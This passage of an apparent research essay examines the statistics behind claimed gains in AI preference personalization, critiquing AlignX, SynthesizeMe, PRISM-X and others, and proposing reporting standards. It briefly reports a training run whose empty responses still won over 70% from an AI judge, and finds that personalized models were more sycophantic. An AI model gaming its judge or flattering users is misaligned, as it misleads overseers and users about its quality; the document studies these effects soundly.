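|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 60.2% | 60.5% | +0.3 points |
| DeBERTa | 97.9% | 96.7% | −1.2 points |
| Skywork | 60.9% | 61.5% | +0.6 points |
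| GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | −18.7 points |

Random selection is clearly better with GPT-5-mini as the judge, while the methods are about equal with the other three judges. Seed variation can't explain this difference, since the standard deviations under GPT-5-mini were only about 1 point. But each judge also labelled the training pairs, so the trained models differ across the four rows, and the experiment can't separate a judge's effect on training from its effect on the final score.

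Training on a judge's verdicts can also teach a model to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, all 16 sampled responses were empty after 500 training steps, yet the judge gave the model a win rate above 70%.

An AI judge's uncorrected verdicts can be misleading even when the judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which researchers often call "almost perfect". Tests on the judge's raw verdicts still found a difference between equally good methods about 37% of the time, instead of 5%. For ratings on a scale, the risk of such false positives was highest when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9, probably because a judge at that level has little random error, so even a small consistent bias becomes statistically significant.

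Asking the judge again doesn't remove a consistent bias either. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when sampled at a temperature of 1. Averaging repeated verdicts can smooth out such changes, but a judge that favours long answers will still favour them. Adjusting for length can also make the results worse, because longer answers are sometimes better. On a set of summaries where people's quality scores rose with length, the adjustment made it harder to identify the best ones. A team therefore needs human labels from its own task to tell whether a judge's preference for length is an error.

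## Do the reported gains from personalization hold up?

Only some of the reported gains hold up. Training a model on people's preferences clearly makes people like it more, but most of that gain comes from data pooled across many people. In an experiment with 530 people, tailoring the model to each individual added only 1.46 points on a 100-point scale, which was barely detectable. Several other published gains depend on a handful of test pairs, on personas written by an AI model, or on ratings from AI judges instead of users.

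### AlignX and its million users

In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AlignX's 1,311,622 examples. The in-context version receives a user's persona in the prompt, while the preference-bridged version receives a list of preferences that another model extracted from the persona. The abstract gives an average accuracy gain of 17.06% over existing models.

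The researchers did not follow the million users of the title as individuals. About 93% of the examples come from Reddit, and Li and colleagues discarded the usernames to protect privacy. An AI model rated the comments on each post along 90 dimensions, and software used those ratings to sort the comments into three groups. The researchers drew a "preferred" comment at random from one group and a "rejected" comment from another, so nobody chose between the two. They then built a persona to fit the preferred comment. The persona includes similar comments on other posts, whoever wrote them, and a description of an imagined person. An AI model wrote that description after being given both comments and told which one was "preferred". Li and colleagues acknowledge that AlignX contains little real interaction between users and language models, and call it primarily a testbed.

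They tested the models on four benchmarks. A model is right on a pair if it favours the preferred response more strongly than the original Llama model does. The table compares the better AlignX version, trained on all the data, with the best of three general-purpose models:

| Test | Cases | Best existing model | Better AlignX version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-4 (general qualities such as honesty) | 2,988 | 59.38% | 63.01% | 3.63 points |
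| PRISM | 868 | 66.86% | 68.17% | 1.31 points |
| P-SOUPS (expertise, informativeness, style) | 1,800 | 49.44% | 81.69% | 32.25 points |
| AlignX test set, persona of comments | 3,716 | 50.75% | 59.63% | 8.88 points |
| AlignX test set, persona of choices | 3,716 | 50.11% | 59.66% | 9.55 points |
| AlignX test set, written description | 3,716 | 51.80% | 91.44% | 39.64 points |
| AlignX test set, mixed personas | 3,716 | 51.04% | 75.19% | 24.15 points |

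The seven gains average 17.06 points, which is evidently where the abstract's figure comes from. Four of the seven come from AlignX's own test set, and the largest comes from descriptions whose author knew the answer. The average also uses whichever AlignX version did better on each test. Using the in-context version throughout would lower it to 14.3 points.

PRISM is the only one of the four benchmarks that records real people's choices between chatbot answers, and it shows the smallest gain. All eight PRISM scores in the paper's main table match whole numbers of pairs out of 845, not 868, so the researchers apparently dropped 23 pairs. With 845 pairs, a gain of 1.31 points is 11 pairs. That gain would be statistically significant only if the two models differed on fewer than about 4% of the pairs, which is unlikely for models from different developers.

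In their text, Li and colleagues report a larger PRISM gain, 9.83 points, for a model trained on a random 7% of AlignX. Training on all the data lowered the in-context version's PRISM accuracy from 76.69% to 68.17%, a drop of 72 pairs. If the two scores are treated as separate samples of independent pairs, the 95% interval for the drop is 4.3 to 12.8 points, so the choice of test pairs probably does not explain it. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, but chance differences between training runs could also contribute, and they do not give the number of runs. On the conference's checklist, they answered yes to a question about reporting error bars and whether results come from a single run, and referred to their experiments section. There, they mark some differences as significant but give no confidence intervals.

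#### Win rates from 400 cases

To limit costs, Li and colleagues calculated win rates on 400 random cases from each benchmark. GPT-4 read the user's persona and chose between two responses. Li and colleagues describe both AlignX versions as consistently better than the original Llama model, but only six of the eight comparisons support this. In the other two, the preference-bridged version won 52.42% of the time on UF-P-4 and 51.82% on the AlignX test set. With 400 independent cases, the 95% intervals are about 47.5% to 57.3% and 46.9% to 56.7%, so neither result is distinguishable from 50%.

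The true intervals are wider because GPT-4 could declare a tie and the win rates leave ties out, which leaves fewer comparisons. The 2026 version reports this but does not give the number of ties. Its preprint (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives identical win rates without mentioning ties.

More cases would not resolve a contradiction in the PRISM results. Among the models trained on 7% of the data, the in-context version was 24 points more accurate at scoring existing responses than the preference-bridged version. But when GPT-4 compared new responses from the two versions, it preferred the preference-bridged version 71.62% of the time. Both differences are far too large to be sampling error.

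The 2026 version adds an evaluation by four human annotators on the AlignX test set. They preferred the in-context version to the original Llama model in 45.91% of comparisons and the Llama model in 37.70%, with ties in the rest. For the preference-bridged version, the figures were 50.00% and 40.20%. The paper presents this as further validation but does not give the number of comparisons. Allowing for rounding, the percentages could come from as few as 61 and 102 comparisons, respectively. The results would need about 480 and 360 independent comparisons to be significant.

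#### A gain of 1.7 points on new preferences

Li and colleagues also tested whether training on AlignX helps a model learn preferences that AlignX does not cover. They fine-tuned three models on 6,355 examples about humour and pragmatism, then tested them on 1,000 more. The original Llama model reached 51.82%, the in-context version 53.55% and the preference-bridged version 53.73%. They report that both gains are significant at the 5% level.

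The 2026 version names a paired t-test for its main table, and presumably the same test applies here. For right-or-wrong answers, it gives nearly the same result as McNemar's test. With 1,000 cases, a gain of 1.73 points is significant only if the two models differ on fewer than about 7.8% of them. (Exactly 1,000 cases can't produce these percentages, which have two decimal places. All three fit 1,100 cases, which would raise the limit to 8.6%.)

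Models that are right only slightly more often than a coin toss usually disagree more than that. If these models disagreed on 30% of the cases, the p-value would be about 0.3. They share a starting point and fine-tuning examples, so their rate of disagreement could be low, and publishing the number of cases on which they disagree would show whether it is.

### SynthesizeMe and PersonalRewardBench

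*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses people's actual choices. An AI model generates possible explanations for a user's earlier choices and writes a persona from the explanations that predict other choices well. It also selects some of the user's past choices as examples. An AI judge or reward model then uses the persona and examples to predict what the user will prefer next.

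To test the method, they built PersonalRewardBench from PRISM and 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. They kept users with at least five preference pairs, used GPT-4o-mini to select questions on which tastes might differ, and kept only the pairs on which five AI judges disagreed strongly. This filtering reduced Chatbot Arena from 13,383 users to 131, with 89 for testing. In PRISM, 723 users remained, with 378 for testing.

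The published scores allow an estimate of the number of test pairs. Every reward-model score on Chatbot Arena corresponds to a whole number out of 284, and most of those on PRISM fit 3,033. The last two columns show how clustering by user would affect these totals for two assumed values of the intraclass correlation, if every user supplied the same number of pairs:

| Source | Test users | Test pairs (inferred) | Effective sample size, correlation 0.05 | Effective sample size, correlation 0.2 |
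|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 89 | 284 | about 256 | about 197 |
| PRISM | 378 | about 3,033 | about 2,245 | about 1,260 |

For a PRISM score of 64%, the higher correlation widens the margin of error from 1.7 to 2.6 points. Accounting for users with unusually many pairs and for the overlap between pairs from the same message would widen it further.

#### Two pairs on the leaderboard

The best score on Chatbot Arena was 72.18%, from a reward model with SynthesizeMe personas. The same model without personas scored 71.48%, or two fewer correct pairs. Even if the two models had agreed on every other pair, the exact p-value would be 0.5. On PRISM, the highest score, 64.29%, came from a reward model with no personalization. Ryan and colleagues claim top performance for SynthesizeMe combined with a reward model in the abstract, but state in the main text that these improvements fall within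 the confidence intervals. They therefore recommend the method mainly for AI judges.

The gains for AI judges are larger. On Chatbot Arena, SynthesizeMe raised the best judge's accuracy from 57.57% to 61.97%, which is the 4.4-point gain reported in the abstract. The published margins of error, about 4 points, are what 568 independent judgements would give. That is twice the number of pairs, so each pair was apparently counted twice, once for each order of the two responses. If a judge usually gives the same verdict in both orders, the correct margin could be up to 41% larger. It could be smaller if the judge tends to pick whichever response comes first, because one verdict on each pair would then tend to be right and the other wrong.

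Even with 568 independent judgements per method, an unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.13 for the 4.4-point gain. The gain might be significant in a paired test, but the paper does not include one. The 3.41-point gain on PRISM has stronger support. Its p-value is 0.007 when each pair is counted only once, and it would stay below 0.05 with an intraclass correlation within users of up to about 0.12.

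The personas may not be responsible for these gains. With the largest Llama model as the judge, these were the scores:

| What the judge saw | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| The new question and responses only | 56.69% | 54.35% |
| Persona | 53.70% | 53.84% |
| Examples of the user's past choices | 61.97% | 57.76% |
| Persona and examples | 61.97% | 56.99% |

For this judge, past choices account for the whole gain, and Ryan and colleagues call examples crucial. Personas did help the 8-billion-parameter judge on both datasets. Ryan and colleagues also compared the personas with what PRISM participants said they wanted from a language model. Using GPT-4o-mini, they found a strong match for 56.1% of the personas from the largest model, but also for 46% to 47% when they compared a persona with a random other participant. Much of what the personas contain therefore seems to apply to many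 users.

In a further test of seven judges from other model families, SynthesizeMe improved 12 of 14 results. All the judges answered questions about the same users, so this is weaker evidence than 12 independent improvements would be. The intervals for the three Qwen judges are narrower than those in the main table, with margins as small as 1 point on Chatbot Arena, because they measure variation over five runs. They show whether the gain on these pairs would recur in another run, but not whether it would recur with new users.

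Ryan and colleagues also found that accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each additional past choice the judge could see. They measured accuracy at each number of past choices using only users who had made at least that many, so the group of users changed and became smaller as the number increased. Part of the rise could therefore come from differences between frequent and occasional users.

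Scores on PersonalRewardBench cannot be compared with those in the AlignX paper, even where both use PRISM. In the AlignX paper, GPT-4 was right on 83.33% of the PRISM pairs, but Li and colleagues inspected those pairs by hand and found that most reflected widely shared values, such as friendliness. On PersonalRewardBench's disputed PRISM pairs, none of the AI judges in the paper was right more than 59% of the time.

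### Small gains and large gains

*P-GenRM* presents a personalized reward model that combines a user's own preferences with those of similar users. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of about 2.31% on widely used benchmarks, and about 3% more from extra computation at test time. If the 2.31% means percentage points, it would amount to six or seven pairs on a test the size of PersonalRewardBench's Chatbot Arena half. A test that small would have 80% power to detect a gain of that size only if the two methods differed on fewer than about 2% of the pairs. On a test the size of the PRISM half, they could differ on up to about 21% of the pairs, which is much more realistic.

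Other gains are large enough for a small test to detect. UserAlign, the method in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), asks users about their preferences before choosing a response. In one setting, its win rate was 40.67% with no queries and 86.00% with an average of about 34. The bracketed figures beside these win rates match the standard errors for 150 independent cases. On that basis, the 45-point difference is about nine standard errors, so it would remain significant even with heavy clustering. But 150 cases are too few to choose between the method's more cautious settings, where increasing the average from about 41 queries to 49 raised the win rate from 92.00% to 94.67%, a difference of four cases.

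### PRISM-X: personalization tested on the people it was for

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalized models on the people whose preferences had trained them. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its 1,500 participants returned, from 52 countries. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct;
- the same model trained on the pooled preferences of PRISM participants;
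- the same model trained on those preferences with an additional code for each participant, which lets it adapt to that person;
- a Llama model whose prompt described the participant, using either demographic details alone or also a summary of earlier preferences.

Participants held conversations in four areas: a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each area, they sent an opening message to all four models and picked the best response. They then continued all four conversations, ranked and rated the models, and said how much they would pay for each. This produced 8,473 conversations and more than 67,000 judgements, or about 128 judgements per person.

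The table compares the model trained with individual codes ("tailored") with the generic and pooled models. The corrected p-values control the false discovery rate.

| Measure | Tailored vs generic | Pooled vs generic | Tailored vs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked after the first response | odds 1.46 times as high | odds 1.31 times as high | p = 0.045 (corrected: 0.054) |
| Ranked first after the conversation | 1.7 times as likely | 1.6 times as likely | p = 0.31 |
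| Rating from 0 to 100 | +5.78 points | +4.33 points | +1.46 points (corrected p: 0.035) |
| Weekly price they would pay | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | +$0.10, p = 0.043 (corrected: 0.052) |

Both trained models clearly beat the generic one. In ratings, the tailored model led by 4.47 to 7.10 points (95% interval), but the pooled model achieved three quarters of that lead without information about who the user was. Describing the participant in the prompt produced ratings 3.61 points below the generic model's. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small open models and did not optimize the prompts, so prompting may work better with leading models.

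#### How solid is the 1.46-point gain?

The tailored model's advantage over the pooled one, 1.46 points, is close to the limit of what the experiment could detect. If its standard error is about 0.67 points, as in the comparison with the generic model, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 2.8 points. The minimum detectable difference is 1.9 points. An experiment of this size would detect a true advantage of 1.46 points only about 59% of the time, so the published figure may be somewhat exaggerated.

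The result also depends on how Kirk and colleagues modelled differences between people. In analysing the ratings, they accounted for some participants rating more generously than others, but assumed that each model has the same effect on everyone. If some people benefit more from tailoring than others, each person's four comparisons of the tailored and pooled models will be correlated. A correlation of about 0.08 would be enough to make the tailored model's advantage over the pooled model non-significant. Its lead over the generic model would remain significant even if each person's four comparisons were identical.

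The experiment also used only one trained model of each kind, so it can't separate the benefit of tailoring from differences between training runs. The tailored model did better on every measure, but the measures all come from the same people and conversations, so they are not independent confirmations.

This effect would be hard to detect in a smaller study. Based on the first-response choices, the tailored model would beat the pooled one in about 52.8% of head-to-head comparisons. Detecting that with 80% power takes about 2,470 independent comparisons, and a test with 400 would detect it only about one time in five. The tailored model would beat the generic one about 59% of the time, which takes only about 225 comparisons to detect. An evaluation of ordinary size can therefore show that a personalized model beats a generic one, but usually can't show that personalization is the reason.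 To show that, researchers also need to compare the personalized model with one trained on the same data without user identities.

#### What people were rewarding

Part of the trained models' gain over the generic model reflects longer answers. Their first responses averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model. Each additional 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would pick a response by 57%. Adjusting for length weakened both trained models' advantages, especially the pooled model's, but the tailored model stayed significantly ahead of the generic one.

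The trained models were also more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and did more to build a personal relationship with them. Participants rated responses with these traits higher, even after adjustment for length. Kirk and colleagues warn that these traits may do harm over time, which ratings from a session of under an hour can't measure.

They suggest two reasons why individual tailoring added so little. People may share enough preferences that pooled training suits most of them. Participants may also have returned to the same topics as two years earlier, in which case the pooled model could have inferred some of their preferences from the questions alone. The results apply most directly to the one-third of participants who came back. Tailoring might help more with richer data on each person.

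### Can simulated users replace real ones?

Many personalization studies use simulated users because they are cheap. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the participant's demographic details, stated preferences and description of their values. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations. In the other, it ranked them after holding its own conversations with the models.

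The simulated users reproduced average preferences well. The models' estimated strengths correlated at 0.99 with the human results when GPT-4o read the real conversations, and at 0.98 when it held its own conversations. But these figures come from only four models. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.98 across four points runs from about 0.33 to almost 1, so it is weak evidence that simulated users would rank a new set of models correctly. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it also ranked the pooled model above the tailored one, reversing the human order on the comparison that matters most for personalization.

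Simulated users did much worse at predicting what individual people preferred. Kirk and colleagues compared them with the participants' own consistency, measured by how well each person's ratings matched the rankings they gave in the same trial. The last column is calculated from the published rank correlations:

| Source of the ranking | Same favourite model | Same order for a given pair of models |
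|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% | about 56% |
| GPT-4o after reading the real conversations | 40.1% | about 61% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | about 79% |

Averages can be accurate even when individual predictions are poor, because many of the errors cancel out. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model it saw first as the best 44.9% of the time and the one it saw last 7.2% of the time. Since the order was random, this bias affected every model equally. If one model had always come first, the bias would have distorted the averages too.

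Simulated verdicts that agree with human verdicts 61% of the time would add very little to human labels when estimating a win rate near 50%. If the simulated user is equally accurate whichever response the human prefers, its correlation with the human verdict is about 0.22. Under the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved for AI judges, even an unlimited number of such verdicts would increase the effective number of human labels by only about 5%.

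Conversations from different simulated users were also much more alike than those from different people, most of all on emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o's simulated users tended towards familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, while only humans raised some politically sensitive topics and recent events. A thousand simulated users from one model are therefore in one sense a single cluster, because they share that model's tendencies.

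The tested models were more sycophantic, specific and opinionated with simulated users than with people. The only simulator Kirk and colleagues tested was GPT-4o with a written profile, and they point to newer simulators trained to imitate human behavior, which may do better.

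## What should a paper report for a claimed difference to be credible?

A paper should report how many cases the researchers tested, how many independent sources those cases came from, and how the researchers chose them. It should give the difference between the methods on those cases, with an interval that allows for clustering. It should also report how small a difference the test could detect, how many comparisons the researchers made, and whether anyone checked the AI judge against human judgments. Researchers already have the data for most of this. Conference checklists include error bars but little of the rest.

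### What existing rules require

NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, rejects papers submitted without its checklist. One of the 16 questions is whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors can answer yes if they report this at least for the experiments that support their main claims. They should also explain which source of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

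Authors may answer no if they give a good reason, and the checklist's example is that error bars would take too much computation. That is a fair reason for not measuring variation between training runs, which requires training more models. But authors can calculate the uncertainty from the choice of test cases using scores they already have, so the same reason doesn't justify leaving it out.

Conferences on language processing use ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*. It asks for the size of each data split, even for well-known benchmarks, because a small difference may be significant on a large test set but not on a small one. It also asks whether each result is a single run, an average or the best of several runs.

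The most detailed official advice on planning a test is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and it wrote the guidance for independent evaluators. The table compares the three sets of rules:

| Information | NeurIPS | ACL | International Network |
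|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the test set | as part of the data splits | yes | choose it by power analysis where possible |
| How researchers chose the cases | as part of the data splits | as part of the data splits | yes, for the tuning and evaluation sets |
| Uncertainty | yes, or a reason | yes, or a reason | yes |
| Clusters | only as a possible limitation | only as a possible limitation | no |
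| Minimum detectable difference | no | no | only through power analysis |
| Number of comparisons | only whether unreported experiments used more computing | results of searches for the best settings | a record of settings tried |
| Check of AI judges against people | no | no | yes |
| Results for each case | encourages release of data and code | no | keep full logs |

The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out tests of AI agents, red-teaming and tests of how models tend to behave, which together make up much of alignment research.

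The International Network suggests tuning prompts on 70% to 80% of the items and keeping the other 20% to 30% for the final evaluation, so that evaluators don't tune on the cases they report. On a 500-item benchmark, this leaves only 100 to 150 items for the final evaluation, which gives a margin of error of 8 to 10 points for a score near 50%. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of each set usually matters more. For a benchmark of this size, it would often be better to tune on 50 items and evaluate on 450.

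The US government has also produced voluntary guidance. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 31, 2026, includes a section on analysing and reporting results. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend explicit statistical models for benchmark results. NIST, which published their work, wants evaluators to disclose their model's assumptions and state whether a score describes performance on one benchmark or on similar questions in general.

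Two other standards were designed for different kinds of work. REFORMS (Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is a 32-item checklist for scientists who use machine learning in their own fields. It covers sample size, uncertainty and overlap between training and test data. STREAM (2025) is for the reports AI companies publish about their models' dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It covers the number of test items and the uncertainty of the results.

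#### Do the rules work?

There is little evidence on whether asking about error bars leads more papers to report them. Bean and colleagues audited benchmark papers from 2018 to 2024 and found that 16% used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test. NeurIPS was already asking about error bars in 2021, but the published figure doesn't separate papers from before and after the question appeared.

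A "yes" on a checklist is weak evidence by itself, as the AlignX paper's answer about error bars showed. Readers can now check such answers more easily because, under the policy in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), completed checklists appear with accepted papers. Under the same policy, a misleading answer can get a submission rejected before review.

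Reviewers enforce rules on code more strictly than rules on uncertainty. Under NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), reviewers should reject a submission that presents an evaluation tool without code unless its authors have a convincing reason. They should assess "statistical soundness" in papers on evaluation methods, but the corresponding instruction for new benchmarks covers task design, item selection and the evaluation setup without mentioning statistics.

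### A minimum standard

Miller suggests publishing the number of questions and clusters beside each score, with its standard error below, and a separate table of paired differences. The standard proposed here adds information about how researchers arrived at the comparison:

| What to report | Why readers need it | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Counts at every step from headline size to evaluated sample, and the number of training runs | Precision depends on the evaluated sample, and each filter changes what the score describes | None |
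| Number of clusters and effective sample size, with the intraclass correlation used | Cases from one source can carry much less information than their number suggests | None |
| The rule and random seed that chose the subset | Others can repeat the draw and see which cases it left out | None |
| The paired difference, with a 95% interval that allows for clustering | Two separate scores don't show how precisely the test measured the gap between them | None |
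| The minimum detectable difference, fixed in advance | A test may be too small to find any improvement worth having | None to calculate, but a larger test may cost money |
| The number of comparisons made, including unpublished ones | The best of many results looks good partly by chance | None, if the team keeps records |
| The AI judge's agreement with people, measured separately for each method | A judge that favours one method biases the difference | Human labels |
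| Results for each case | Others can check every calculation | Little, unless the data are private |

Reporting the random seed used to choose a subset of test cases is useful only if the team fixed the seed before seeing any scores. A team that draws ten random subsets and keeps the most favourable one can truthfully report its seed, but the difference will still be inflated. Using every available test case also avoids this problem.

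To plan a comparison of right-or-wrong answers, a team needs the discordance rate d, the design effect, and the smallest difference δ that would matter in practice:

test cases needed = 7.85 × d × design effect / δ²

A team can estimate the discordance rate and the intraclass correlation from a pilot or from published results for similar models. If neither source is available, the team can report the result for a range of plausible values.

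Checking the AI judge against human labels is the main item that costs money. If a person takes three minutes to compare two responses, 200 labels take ten hours. The team should draw the cases to label at random from its own test. UK AISI recommends a regression with a coefficient for the effect of replacing a human grader with an AI one, and this works for pass-or-fail grades, ratings and counts of mistakes. When the goal is to compare two methods, the regression also needs a term for any difference in the judge's error between them, because an error of the same size on both largely cancels out.

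Extra training runs can cost far more than human labels. A team that can't afford more runs can still report a credible result by limiting its claim to the specific models it trained.

### An invented paper, before and after

Suppose that the abstract of an invented paper makes this claim:

> Our method, trained on 840,000 preference pairs from 12,000 users, predicts individual preferences significantly better than the strongest existing method (68% against 64%, p = 0.03).

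Its authors could answer yes to the NeurIPS question about statistical significance. The completed reporting table gives a different impression:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Counts | 840,000 pairs from 12,000 users in all; 42,000 pairs from 600 test users; 9,000 contested pairs from 480 of those users; 600 pairs evaluated; one training run per method |
| Clusters | 120 users with five pairs each; intraclass correlation of the differences 0.10; design effect 1.4; effective sample size 429 |
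| Subset rule | An AI judge picked the contested pairs. Software then drew 120 users, and five pairs from each, with seed 17, before any scoring |
| Paired difference | Only the new method was right on 72 pairs and only the existing one on 48. Difference 4.0 points, 95% interval −0.2 to 8.2 |
| Minimum detectable difference | Not fixed in advance; about 6 points for this design |
| Comparisons | The team scored four versions of its method on these pairs and published the best. The p-value is 0.06 before correction and 0.25 after |
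| Judge validation | The scores use people's own choices, so no judge affected them directly. Nobody checked the judge that picked the contested pairs |
| Results for each case | 3,000 rows, covering 600 pairs and five models |

The original p-value came from McNemar's test, which treats the 600 pairs as independent and gives an interval of 0.4 to 7.6 points. Accounting for clustering by user widens the interval by about 18%, just enough to include zero, though an intraclass correlation below 0.065 would have kept it above zero. The choice among four versions is a more serious problem. If the versions were equally good and their results had a correlation of 0.8, publishing the best would add about 1 point to the apparent advantage.

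The evidence supports this claim:

> On 600 contested preference pairs from 120 new users, the best of four versions of our method was right 68% of the time, and the strongest existing method was right 64% of the time. The difference is 4.0 points (95% interval −0.2 to 8.2, clustered by user, not corrected for our choosing the best version). We trained each method once. We need a larger test on new users to tell whether the advantage is real.

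The abstract can still mention the 840,000 training pairs, as long as readers don't take them for the evidence behind the 4 points.

The team could run a larger test on contested pairs from another 360 test users, about 6,750 in all. People have already labeled these pairs, so the team would only need to run the two models. It could choose one version now and score it once on those pairs. With the same discordance rate and intraclass correlation, the effective sample size would be about 2,430 and the minimum detectable difference about 2.5 points. Because the team would have chosen the version before seeing these pairs, the new estimate wouldn't need a correction for choosing among the four versions.

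### Objections

#### It costs too much

A team whose test cases are expensive can meet the standard with a small test, because the standard requires the team to report the interval, however wide it is.

Teams can also save money by deciding during a test how many cases to run. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues argue in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that fixed-size benchmarks are inefficient because choosing between two models and ranking many of them require different amounts of data. They recommend sequential testing, in which a team checks results as they arrive and stops according to a rule set in advance.

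UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that keeps sampling where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. In *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, a typical test had 200 items with ten attempts at each. Across nine validation settings, the tool removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions. Part of that reduction came from cutting repeated attempts, which added little precision.

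A paper that used a rule to stop collecting data early should state the rule and report a confidence interval designed for it. If a team runs an ordinary 5% test at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the false-positive rate rises to about 14%.

#### Significance tests become a ritual

Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, objects to "statistics creep" in the NeurIPS checklist. Recht thinks the single question from 2021, about error bars over random seeds, was a reasonable way to check whether a result is stable. By 2023 the question also covered other information about statistical significance, and the 2026 version has nine guidelines attached.

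This objection is reasonable. Most benchmarks are not random samples from a defined population, so a standard error can look more meaningful than it is. Requiring a p-value can also lead people to rely on it instead of their judgement. In the invented paper, accounting for clustering raises the p-value from 0.03 to 0.06. That change should not take a reader from believing the result to dismissing it, because under both analyses the data are compatible with anything from almost no improvement to a gain of about 8 points.

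For this reason, the minimum standard is a difference and an interval, with no threshold for significance. The standard also answers the question in Recht's title, because a team that names its clusters has to decide whether its claim is about new users, new prompts or only the cases it tested. But teams can still fill in any checklist mechanically.

#### Large effects need no test

Some differences are obvious from the counts. With 50 independent cases per method, the margin of error on the difference between two separate scores is at most about 20 points, so a 45-point lead doesn't need a formal test. The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's sandbox evaluation is also clear from the counts.

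For a very large effect, reporting the number of cases, clusters and training runs is usually enough, and a power calculation adds nothing. Readers still need those counts because a 45-point lead on 50 variants of one template may not hold on other templates, and training runs can differ widely, as Oh and colleagues found.

#### Exploratory work can't plan ahead

Researchers looking for unexpected behaviour don't know in advance which difference they will find. Requiring them to report a planned minimum detectable difference would discourage this work or lead them to invent a plan afterwards. They should instead label the finding as exploratory, say roughly how many comparisons they looked at, and claim a general difference only if a new test supports it.

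*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how search and other settings affect models' answers, is a good example. Its statistical models account for repeated answers to the same prompt. The study applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons across its main tests, labels the remaining analyses as exploratory, and reports their p-values uncorrected. These labels would be misleading if a team assigned them after seeing the results, because the team could shorten the list of main tests until the correction no longer mattered.

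#### A precise score can measure the wrong thing

The most important limit of this standard is that a thousand independent verdicts can give a narrow interval around a quantity nobody should want to increase. In PRISM-X, people rated more sycophantic answers higher, and adding participants would only have made the estimate of that preference more precise.

The International Network warns that automated grading creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily score. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, and to justify how the test relates to real use. Statistics can't replace this justification. When money is short, a few hundred choices by real users are often better evidence about personalization than several thousand by simulated users, even though the smaller sample gives a wider confidence interval.

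A paper should report the interval even when its score is only loosely related to what matters, because readers also need to know how imprecise the score is.

### Preregistration or open results?

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, the test cases and the analysis before collecting the data. The International Network considers it best practice. It describes a version in which evaluators review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they get access to the model. The main alternative is publishing the results for each case.

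Preregistration prevents selection better than case-by-case results do, because those results can't reveal a version that the team tested and never mentioned. If the plan names one version, one subset and one main comparison, readers can see whether the paper followed it. But when the benchmark is public and a trial run takes an hour, a team can easily look at the results first and register afterwards. Preregistration also doesn't correct a bad analysis, since a team could preregister an interval that ignores clustering and then follow its plan exactly.

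Open results are better at exposing mistakes, and readers don't have to trust claims about timing. Several questions about personalization and research judgement remain open only because the papers report totals, and Chandrahas had the same problem with MMLU. With each model's answers, anyone could run the missing paired tests for AlignX and SynthesizeMe, or check whether newer models really do worse than Fable 5 on TASTE.

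Other teams can also use published task-by-task results as a free pilot when planning their own tests. Qiu used public results for ten systems on SWE-bench Verified to predict how much less precise a 40-task test would be if the tasks came from fewer repositories. For tests with two, four or eight repositories, the predictions were within 3% of the median for 119 other systems.

Item-level results can also show what kind of extra data would help, which average scores alone cannot. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models were more consistent across attempts but varied more between questions. On questions about logical fallacies, the reverse was true. A larger test of the table task would therefore gain more from new questions, while repeated attempts would help more on the fallacy task.

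If a paper can include only one safeguard, open results are the better choice, because they take less work and also help later researchers. Preregistration is worth the extra effort when a team has many versions to choose from and a strong interest in the outcome, as when a company tests whether its own model is safe enough to release. The two work best together, because readers can see from the public plan which comparison mattered and use the data to check whether the team analysed it correctly.

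Published preference data may reveal private information, and future models may train on published test questions. A team can keep the text private and still publish what a paired, clustered analysis needs, which is a code for each case, a code for its cluster, the name of the model and the score. But outsiders then can't check whether the labels or the judge's verdicts were right.

### Software

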